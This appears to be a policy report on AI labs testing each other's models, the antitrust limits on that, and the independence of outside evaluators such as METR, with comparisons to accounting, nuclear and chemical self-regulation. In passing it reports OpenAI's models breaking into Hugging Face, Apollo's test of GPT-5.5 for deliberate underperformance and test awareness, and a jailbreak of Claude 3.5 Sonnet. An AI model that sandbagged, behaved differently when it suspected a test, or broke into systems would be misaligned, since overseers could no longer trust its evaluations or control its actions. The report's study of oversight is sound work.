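By the time OpenAI and Anthropic published their reports in 2025, newer models were already replacing the ones they had tested. Rival testing can hold companies to account only if they repeat it with each generation of models. For that, each company needs reliable access to the other's models, a benefit from taking part, protection for its secrets and confidence that the exchange is legal. Leaving must also have consequences, or a company can quit as soon as the results start to harm it.

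Both companies said they wanted to continue testing each other's models. They planned to add tests for bias and responses to mental health risks, and hoped that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta would run similar tests, iAfrica reported. Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers behind the tests, hoped such testing would become a "regular practice". More than a year later, no second round has appeared.

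### Who controls the access

On July 29, 2025, a few weeks after the two companies finished their tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI's Access to Claude Model*. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5, and called this a direct violation of its terms of service. Those terms bar customers from using Claude to "build a competing product or service", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

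OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with its own models at coding, writing and safety, The American Bazaar reported. The same comparison can serve as a safety test or as product research, and the company providing access can't easily tell from the requests which it is. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the practice as industry-standard benchmarking that also improved safety (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). OpenAI was also disappointed because its API remained open to Anthropic, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude*.

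Anthropic didn't rule out further testing by rivals. It promised to keep access open for "benchmarking and safety evaluations", but left itself to decide what counts as a safety evaluation. The two companies still published their reports together on August 27, four weeks after the cut-off. The dispute evidently didn't stop them from finishing a shared project, though by then neither needed access to the other's models.

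Companies restrict rivals partly because a developer can cheaply copy some of a stronger model's abilities by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. In April 2026, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had joined forces to stop Chinese groups from replicating their work. Safety tests also collect a rival's answers in bulk. In the 2025 exchange, Anthropic's main auditor gathered at most about 26,000 answers from each OpenAI model (16 in each of 1,000 conversations and 40 in each of 250). A company that wanted to copy a model could buy far more answers through ordinary accounts. Tests of released models therefore add little to the risk, and the agreement the two companies discussed in 2026 would have reduced it further by forbidding either to keep the other's data.

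Unreleased models are a harder problem. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that access to them could let a competitor infer market-sensitive information. But tests of these models are also the most useful, because the developer can still fix faults before release. The 2026 agreement would have excluded unreleased models.

### Why an exchange may last by being gentle

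An exchange gives each company a second opinion on its own models and a chance to try its tests on unfamiliar ones. Anthropic expects exchanges to stay a small part of its testing and prefers openly released tools that any developer can run without a contract or help from Anthropic's staff. However, a company that runs a shared tool on its own model still decides what to publish. The public gets an independent report only if somebody else does the testing, and that report benefits the companies less than it benefits everyone else. Because a company's stake in an exchange is modest, it could end the exchange for a minor reason.

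A company that wants a rival to keep exchanging tests may soften its reports. Suppose it finds a serious flaw in the rival's model. A harsh report would bring it 3 units of benefit once, in customers or attention, but the rival would then end the exchange, and each later round would have been worth 1 unit. If the company values each round at 80% of the one before it (a discount factor of 0.8), the lost rounds are worth 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, which adds up to 0.8/(1 − 0.8), or 4. That is more than 3, so the company does better by publishing a mild report. With a discount factor of 0.7, the lost rounds are worth 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so the harsh report is better for the company, as it is at any discount factor below 0.75.

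A company's discount factor depends on both its patience and the chance that the next round will happen. If it values the next round at 95% of this one but sees a one-in-four chance that a legal dispute will stop it, its discount factor is about 0.71, and it will test its rival harshly. So the more secure the exchange looks, the more each examiner has to lose by being frank. An exchange may last for years because the examiners are gentle, and an outsider who reads a series of mild reports can't tell whether the models are sound or the examiners are being polite.

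In the 2025 reports, each company published results that embarrassed the other, such as Anthropic's finding that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easy to misuse. But OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when Anthropic's report came out, so a harsh finding about the older models probably won Anthropic few customers. A serious flaw in a flagship model in its first month on sale would be a much better test of how the two companies treat each other.

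A binding contract could weaken the incentive to write mild reports. Suppose the companies had to complete two more rounds whatever the reports contained. The loss from a harsh report would then begin only in the third round. At a discount factor of 0.8 it would total 0.512/0.2, or about 2.6, so a harsh report would again be in the testing company's interest. The tested company could still retaliate with a harsh report of its own, which would be unpleasant for both companies but useful to the public. The agreement discussed in 2026 would have been legally binding and covered a series of tests, so it might have weakened the incentive to be mild if the companies had signed it.

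### What competition law allows

Agreements between competitors are subject to competition law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, meaning that they are illegal whatever the reasons for them. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

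Joint testing is probably lawful. Felstead thinks courts would uphold most safety collaborations under the rule of reason, including companies attacking each other's models to find weaknesses. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 also guarantees that courts will judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and it defines these ventures to include testing and the exchange of research information. If the companies notify the authorities of their venture, anyone who successfully sues them can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. The guarantee applies only to companies with a contract, which is another reason to prefer a formal agreement over the informal arrangement of 2025.

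An agreement to hold models back is much riskier, because a court could treat it as a limit on output. Safety may not be a defence. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering, and the Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for defecting, would also prove an illegal agreement. The law firm Holland & Knight suggests in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court would look more favourably on companies that invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable.

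Two labs that test each other's models and publish the results are on fairly safe legal ground. If they also agree that neither will release a model that fails the other's test, the exchange starts to look like a joint limit on output. Felstead finds a version in which each lab signs separately with a shared auditor easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product. The legally safest exchange is therefore one in which the labs agree on no consequence for a bad result. A company can partly get around this by announcing on its own that it will hold back any model that fails, because Section 1 covers agreements, not decisions a company makes alone.

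### The cartel charge

The legal risk became concrete in September 2026, after the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on slowing frontier AI development. Critics called the informal understanding a cartel, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. On September 18, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies in federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They seek triple damages and argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

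*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no leaked documents. The plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They don't claim the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a waiver from competition law, which the plaintiffs cite as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was risky. They also cite a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

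The companies can reply that they kept competing. In the weeks after the essay, Anthropic released two new models and OpenAI began rolling out a new version of ChatGPT. But the plaintiffs complain about the pace of improvement, and the number of launches doesn't show how fast the models improved. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage joint safety work, or at least public remarks about it. Fewer public remarks would be a loss, because outsiders can't check an exchange they don't know about.

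AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* makes a related criticism of joint testing, arguing that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can pass it. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few "commercially aligned companies" write the rules behind an antitrust waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Both objections are weaker against an exchange that any developer can join and that sets no pass mark. They would be much stronger if customers or governments treated a pass from the leading labs as a condition of doing business.

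### Guidance but no exemption

American officials have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an exemption at the same time. Stanley Woodward, who heads antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, was more open. He said the government was considering updating its guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks, and that any frontier lab could have a meeting but none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

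The existing cybersecurity guidance, from 2014, assured companies they could share technical details of threats as long as they avoided topics such as prices and business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers it a useful model for sharing flaws found in AI models, but not for discussing release dates or the pace of development. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Lehane also didn't think OpenAI needed a waiver to discuss safety with its rivals.

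The companies do lack up-to-date written rules on collaborating with competitors. The US agencies withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024 and later asked for comments on a replacement, according to American Action Forum. The comment period closed in May 2026, and AI Central reported no replacement. The old guidelines would not have helped much. They offered a "safety zone" to collaborators that together held no more than 20% of a market, or to research ventures that faced at least three independent rivals, and Felstead doubts that frontier labs would have qualified.

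The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) put the question to a panel of competition experts. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department reviews a specific plan in advance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Guidance describes only what the agencies will do, however, so private plaintiffs like the four subscribers could still sue.

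The European Union draws a similar line. Article 101 of its main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but EuPC's *Questions and Answers on adoption of the new Horizontal Block Exemption Regulations* (2023) explains that companies may cooperate if the benefits are large enough. Huijts's *Pacing Frontier AI Models* concludes that labs could discuss common safety standards if they took care not to obstruct new entrants, but that an agreement to limit output would be a different matter. European companies at least have current guidance, in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023). EU officials, too, seem to have little sympathy for a joint slowdown. *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the EU's top competition enforcer argued in September 2026 that competition in AI reduces risk.

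### Accountants who reviewed one another

Other industries have asked competitors to check one another for decades. The closest parallel to AI labs testing each other is American accounting. In 1977 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants set up a programme whose members had to let another firm review their quality controls every three years. Joining was voluntary until about 1990, when the institute began requiring it for member firms that audited listed companies. The largest firms reviewed one another, and in about 25 years none of them failed a review.

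In 2001 Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen, then one of the five biggest accounting firms, and gave it a favourable report. Andersen publicised the result in January 2002, a month after its client Enron had filed for bankruptcy. Andersen had approved accounts in which Enron overstated its profits by $586 million over several years. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people, collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

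Congress responded in July 2002 by creating a public inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), with its own staff and the power to fine firms. It inspects the biggest firms every year. In 2023, its inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they examined, the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. The inspectors deliberately pick some risky audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower. They also examine individual audits closely, whereas the peer reviewers concentrated on a firm's general procedures. Even so, it's hard to reconcile that figure with a quarter of a century in which no large firm failed peer review.

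Some of the reviews did have value. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, found that accounting firms gained clients after clean reviews and lost them after critical ones. Most firms in the programme were small, and their reviewers could criticise them without expecting much trouble in return. But there were five biggest firms, about as many as there are frontier AI labs. Each had to expect a review from another of the five, and a scandal at one could damage the reputation of all.

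### Nuclear operators and chemical makers

American nuclear operators have a better record. In 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff on loan from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but the heads of the other companies learn them. The industry's mutual insurer also charges higher premiums for plants with bad grades.

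The average American reactor produced 56% of its maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, and the country has not had another accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. Output measures reliability more directly than safety, though a well-run reactor has fewer emergency shutdowns. Stricter regulation and changes of ownership also contributed, so INPO isn't responsible for all of the improvement.

Private grades from peers are not always enough to make a company act. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, as the political scientist Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the company's top executives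 left.

Nuclear operators also had less reason than AI labs to exploit one another's failures. Most of them sold electricity in areas where they had no competitor, so a plant didn't gain customers when another got a bad grade. The one-off gain of 3 in the harsh-report example would have been close to zero for them. They had a strong common interest in preventing accidents, because another one anywhere could have turned the public against every plant in the country.

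The chemical industry had a similar common interest but weaker enforcement. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the industry's main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes of safe and clean practice, but in its early years the programme had no independent inspections and no real penalty for members that broke their promises.

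Responsible Care is the US chemical industry's self-regulation programme. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members improved their toxic emissions more slowly than other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that joining raised a plant's air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants studied was falling by about 4% a year, so members lost roughly four years of progress. Companies with poor records may have joined to improve their image. The industry association later required members to obtain certification from outside auditors.

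Accounting and nuclear power both relied on peer reviewers, so the use of peers doesn't explain why the reviews worked better in nuclear power. The nuclear reviewers gained nothing when another plant failed, and they were backed by an insurer and a regulator that could make a bad result expensive. The accountants had a regulator too, the Securities and Exchange Commission, but it relied largely on the peer reviews and had no inspectors of its own checking the firms' audits. The chemical companies risked little by breaking their promises.

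On these points, AI labs are closer to the accountants and the chemical companies. They compete for the same customers, so each can benefit from a rival's bad result, and they lose very little by leaving an exchange. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI in 2025, it kept its customers and its right to sell models. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face may have given the labs more of a common interest, since an incident at one now brings political pressure on all of them. But for leaving to have serious consequences, someone outside the exchange would have to penalize labs that left, for example an insurer that charged more for an untested model or a government that refused to buy one.

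## Independent evaluators and the pressures on them

Independent evaluators avoid the two main weaknesses of testing by rivals: the motive to find fault and the use of tests built around the tester's own models. But competition still affects them, because they depend on the labs for access to unreleased models, and a lab that grants access has to consider what its competitors might learn from the evaluators.

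### Who pays, who chooses and what they see

METR relies on donations. According to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before August 2026. The donors include foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute. A contract with the European Union's AI Office provides a small additional amount. METR takes no payment from the labs and refuses donations from their employees.

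A lab therefore can't punish METR by cutting its funding, but it can refuse to show METR the next model. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024) that it had no formal arrangement to audit any company and no promise of access. Its access has grown greatly since then but still depends on the companies' consent.

Apollo Research, a British evaluator that began in 2023 with philanthropic grants, specialises in deception and scheming. For that work it needs to read a model's reasoning, which OpenAI has allowed Apollo and METR to do since GPT-5. When Apollo tested GPT-5.5, it gave the model reason to think that high scores might lead its makers to remove the ability being tested or block the release, then checked whether it failed on purpose. GPT-5.5 answered correctly anyway. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment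 test, compared with none in the comparison samples. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed this reason to doubt the result.

OpenAI tells evaluators how to get the best performance out of its models, and asks those who measure abilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent. This reduces the set-up bias that affected Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models in 2025, but it also means that the company being tested supplies part of the test method.

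Taxpayers fund the government institutes. The UK's institute has built one of the largest safety testing teams in the world since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. What was then called the US AI Safety Institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before and after release. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch and got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*.

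Commercial firms are newer to this work. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. These firms have staff and experience, but they also want repeat business. Accenture has a separate partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to corporate customers.

The developer usually controls the terms of an outside evaluation, whoever pays for it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the labs' industry association, says its members carry out external assessments "where appropriate". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which makes their tests less rigorous and their conclusions less certain.

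### What the labs wanted in October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets.

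They also feared that embedded evaluators would take those secrets to a competitor. One of the people said the companies had discussed having their own employees observe evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

The fear is reasonable, because an embedded evaluator may learn how a company trains its models and how good the next one is, which any rival would like to know. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. But evaluators are small organisations that attackers have reason to target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and ran up a large bill in credits. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR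 had accidentally left exposed. The attempt failed, and METR (2026) called both incidents near-misses.

The proposed precautions would have drawbacks. Employees may speak less frankly to an evaluator if a colleague is watching. Barring evaluators from working at two labs would make it harder for anyone to compare the labs. It would also make each evaluator more dependent on a single company, because an evaluator who works with two labs can keep working after a dispute with one of them.

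Companies and evaluators would disagree about publication even with perfect security. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information labs regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. This leads to arguments and to redactions, in which an evaluator removes passages from a report before publication at the company's request. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

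Anthropic's position seems to have softened quickly. According to Reuters' sources, both companies still wanted strict editorial control on October 5, but talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed by October 8. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. On October 15 it announced terms that divide evaluators into three tiers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

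| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question those redactions publicly without revealing what they cover.

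The weak point is the first tier, where Anthropic must approve new evaluators' reports. Anthropic says it needs this approval while evaluators learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. But new evaluators are also the easiest to replace, and Anthropic decides which of them move up. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review. This gives SecureBio a reason to write a review that Anthropic likes, even if nobody at either organisation intends it.

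OpenAI described simpler terms to Reuters. It said that it doesn't seek approval over the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. It also wants both sides to agree on scope and access before testing starts, and to disclose methods and conflicts of interest.

The evaluators had already set out minimum conditions in a public letter in September, which more than 200 researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On October 14 METR added that developers should allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish on time, and disclose redactions and limits on access. The companies' terms partly meet the demands for control of findings and broad access. Reuters reported no protection from retaliation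 in either company's terms, and a lab can retaliate by choosing a different evaluator next time. The White House accord signed in late September calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to conduct it.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to study what the models had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the study in unusual detail.

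OpenAI set the scope of METR's evaluation, which covered the models' behaviour between June 26 and July 13 but not earlier incidents during training, the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they raised questions in their first report about how OpenAI had put together the data, the company invited them back for two more days. They noted in their second report that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. They learned only on this third visit that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was actually the name of one of the AI agents. If they had stayed only the original two days, they would have worked from poorer data and probably published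 that mistake.

METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers have to trust METR on this, but most redacted documents offer less assurance.

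The researchers also wrote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stood by their substantive conclusions. Rivals who test each other also have reason to soften their reports, but a harsh report may at least win them customers. An evaluator with no product has less to gain from a harsh report and can lose its access. METR's disclosure gives readers reason to allow for some softening, but they can't tell from it how much.

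### Checking a company's own account

Evaluators also review companies' own safety arguments. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on models automating AI research. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but found the evidence inadequate. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report to match METR's updated review, so the process seems to have improved at least the text.

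METR's October 20 review examined the argument in Anthropic's August risk report that, as of July, the risk of misaligned models causing catastrophic harm in high-stakes settings was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of their safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

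If the models are safe because they are weak, the risk rises as they improve, and Anthropic's models were improving fast. A reader who learned that METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but not why, would miss this.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This access let METR correct the public account, but outsiders can't examine those examples. METR's review also depended on what Anthropic had looked for and recorded.

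For a second report, on November 5, METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that the redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates.

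Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, admitted that "we redacted a lot". McCandlish's defence, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), was that the details were commercially sensitive and would have given other developers a roadmap for going faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. Both reasons may be sincere, but almost anything that would help a competitor catch up would also speed up AI development, so a lab can nearly always describe a commercial redaction as a safety measure. Someone outside the lab would have to judge whether a redaction was made for commercial or safety reasons.

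McCandlish said this project began well before Anthropic's embedded evaluator programme and was separate from it. The November redactions therefore don't show how Anthropic will carry out its promise of "narrowly defined" redactions.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators, even embedded ones, depend on employees to tell them where the problems are. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

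The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, reports that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned the same week and said that the companies weren't being nearly careful enough.

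Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because only OpenAI has the messages and policies that would settle it. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know, especially if the rule is vague about what evaluators may hear. Whatever happened, other employees now have a reason to say less to METR until OpenAI makes clear what they may share. METR's request for private staff interviews would help only if employees could also be sure of keeping their jobs afterwards.

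### One evaluator at four companies

Early in 2026 METR tried an arrangement that serves some of the same purposes as rival testing without giving rivals access to one another's models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the chain of thought, and to private information such as how they used the models in-house (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). METR wrote a private report for each company. METR says each company could then approve which of its non-public evidence METR published, but had no editorial control over METR's conclusions.

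These terms avoid several problems that OpenAI and Anthropic had when they tested each other's models. METR had no use for the companies' secrets, so it could test unreleased models, which OpenAI and Anthropic had kept out of their exchange. It could also apply the same tests to all four companies and wasn't working towards any one company's launch date. METR considers a periodic review of a whole company more promising than an assessment of one model at the moment of release.

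A pooled report may also make it easier to be open about faults. If METR can describe a fault it found at one of four companies without naming the company, none of them has to worry about losing customers to the other three. But anonymity would also remove the pressure on the worst performer to improve, since readers couldn't tell which company it was.

Pooling information in a joint report depends on each company's consent. xAI did not take part, and a company that expected to look bad could stay out. Pooling also requires one organisation to hold confidential information about several rivals at once. The companies later discussed a ban on individuals working at two labs, which would make this harder. METR could still send separate teams, but they would need to share what they learned to write the report.

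The companies gave METR some information about the architecture of their models, which it used to judge whether a model could do long reasoning without writing it down. The usefulness of reading the chain of thought as a safeguard depends on whether a model can do this. In October, however, Anthropic barred METR's embedded staff from seeing architecture information, among other things, so in this respect the new access seems narrower than the old.

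### Whether anybody acts on the findings

Companies may not act on the faults that evaluators publish. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the first large attempt to count how often they respond. Its four researchers collected 449 frontier-model reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them.

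Most of these didn't describe a danger, but the researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met the criteria the researchers had set in advance for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public.

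A particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, counted as a response only if the company documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Governments did little more than companies. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some uptake in policy, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure may overstate how many dangers companies ignored. A company may fix a problem quietly, because announcing the fix would tell attackers what had been wrong, or fix it in the next model through general training, without recording which complaint prompted the change. OpenAI's improvements in GPT-5 after the 2025 exchange would not meet the study's definition for that reason. A company may also have known about the fault already.

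The study found a documented response to about 14% of the 179 problems. The figure would be the same if companies had fixed only 14% of the problems and always publicly credited the evaluator, or if they had fixed half and given credit for 28% of the fixes. The study can't distinguish these cases, and its conclusion is limited to what the public evidence supports.

The true record could also be worse than the count suggests. The study covers only published reports, and companies have had some power over what evaluators publish, so it may be missing some of the most embarrassing findings. A documented measure may not work, and outsiders can't always check whether it does, as with OpenAI's fix for the GPT-5.5 jailbreak.

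Secret fixes also give outsiders little reason to trust a company. If 154 serious findings have no public response, people can't tell careful companies from negligent ones, and a careful company gains little from being careful. The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. If companies also had to answer every serious finding by a deadline, even with a short explanation of why no change was needed, a missing answer would be evidence of negligence.

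### Shared friends, funders and outlook

Critics say the evaluators are too close to the labs in ways other than payment. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluation groups too closely tied to the top companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

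Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article in a conservative outlet, repeats further links between METR and Anthropic reported by the *New York Post*. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano led, and Christiano was once Amodei's housemate and colleague at OpenAI. The article also points to ties between METR's leaders and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks, founded a major funder associated with the movement and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela.

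METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of donations. The fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. METR's ban on gifts from lab employees doesn't cover investors, who may have more money at stake than most employees.

METR replies that it takes no funding from the labs, and that Christiano joined OpenAI's board after the investigation had ended. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. Researchers add that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier lab are well suited to judge what its models can do. This last point is strong, because an evaluator with no connection to the labs would probably lack the skill to elicit a model's worst behavior.

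Most of the links create an opportunity for bias, but none shows that a result was biased. METR's October review is some evidence against favouritism, because it called Anthropic's case far from adequate. Even without favouritism, evaluators who have thought about AI risk in the same circles as a company's staff may test for the same dangers and miss the same others. A reviewer from outside those circles might ask different questions.

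Evaluators could also be biased towards alarming results. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that findings of frightening new abilities do well with the media, with founders and online, which pushes evaluators towards tests that produce them. METR's donors, too, presumably give because they think AI is dangerous. If so, these incentives counter the pressure from companies that grant access to report mild results, and nobody has measured which is stronger.

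### When the examined choose the examiner

Other industries offer better measurements of what happens when companies pick their own inspectors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, large industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the state's regulator. The researchers sent independent technicians to repeat the auditors' measurements.

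Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine soot and dust), but repeat measurements put the share at 59%. If every plant that failed the audit really was over the limit, then out of every 100 plants, 93 passed and 52 of those were over it too. Knowing that a plant had passed therefore lowered the chance that it was over the limit only from 59% to about 56%, so a pass was almost no evidence of compliance.

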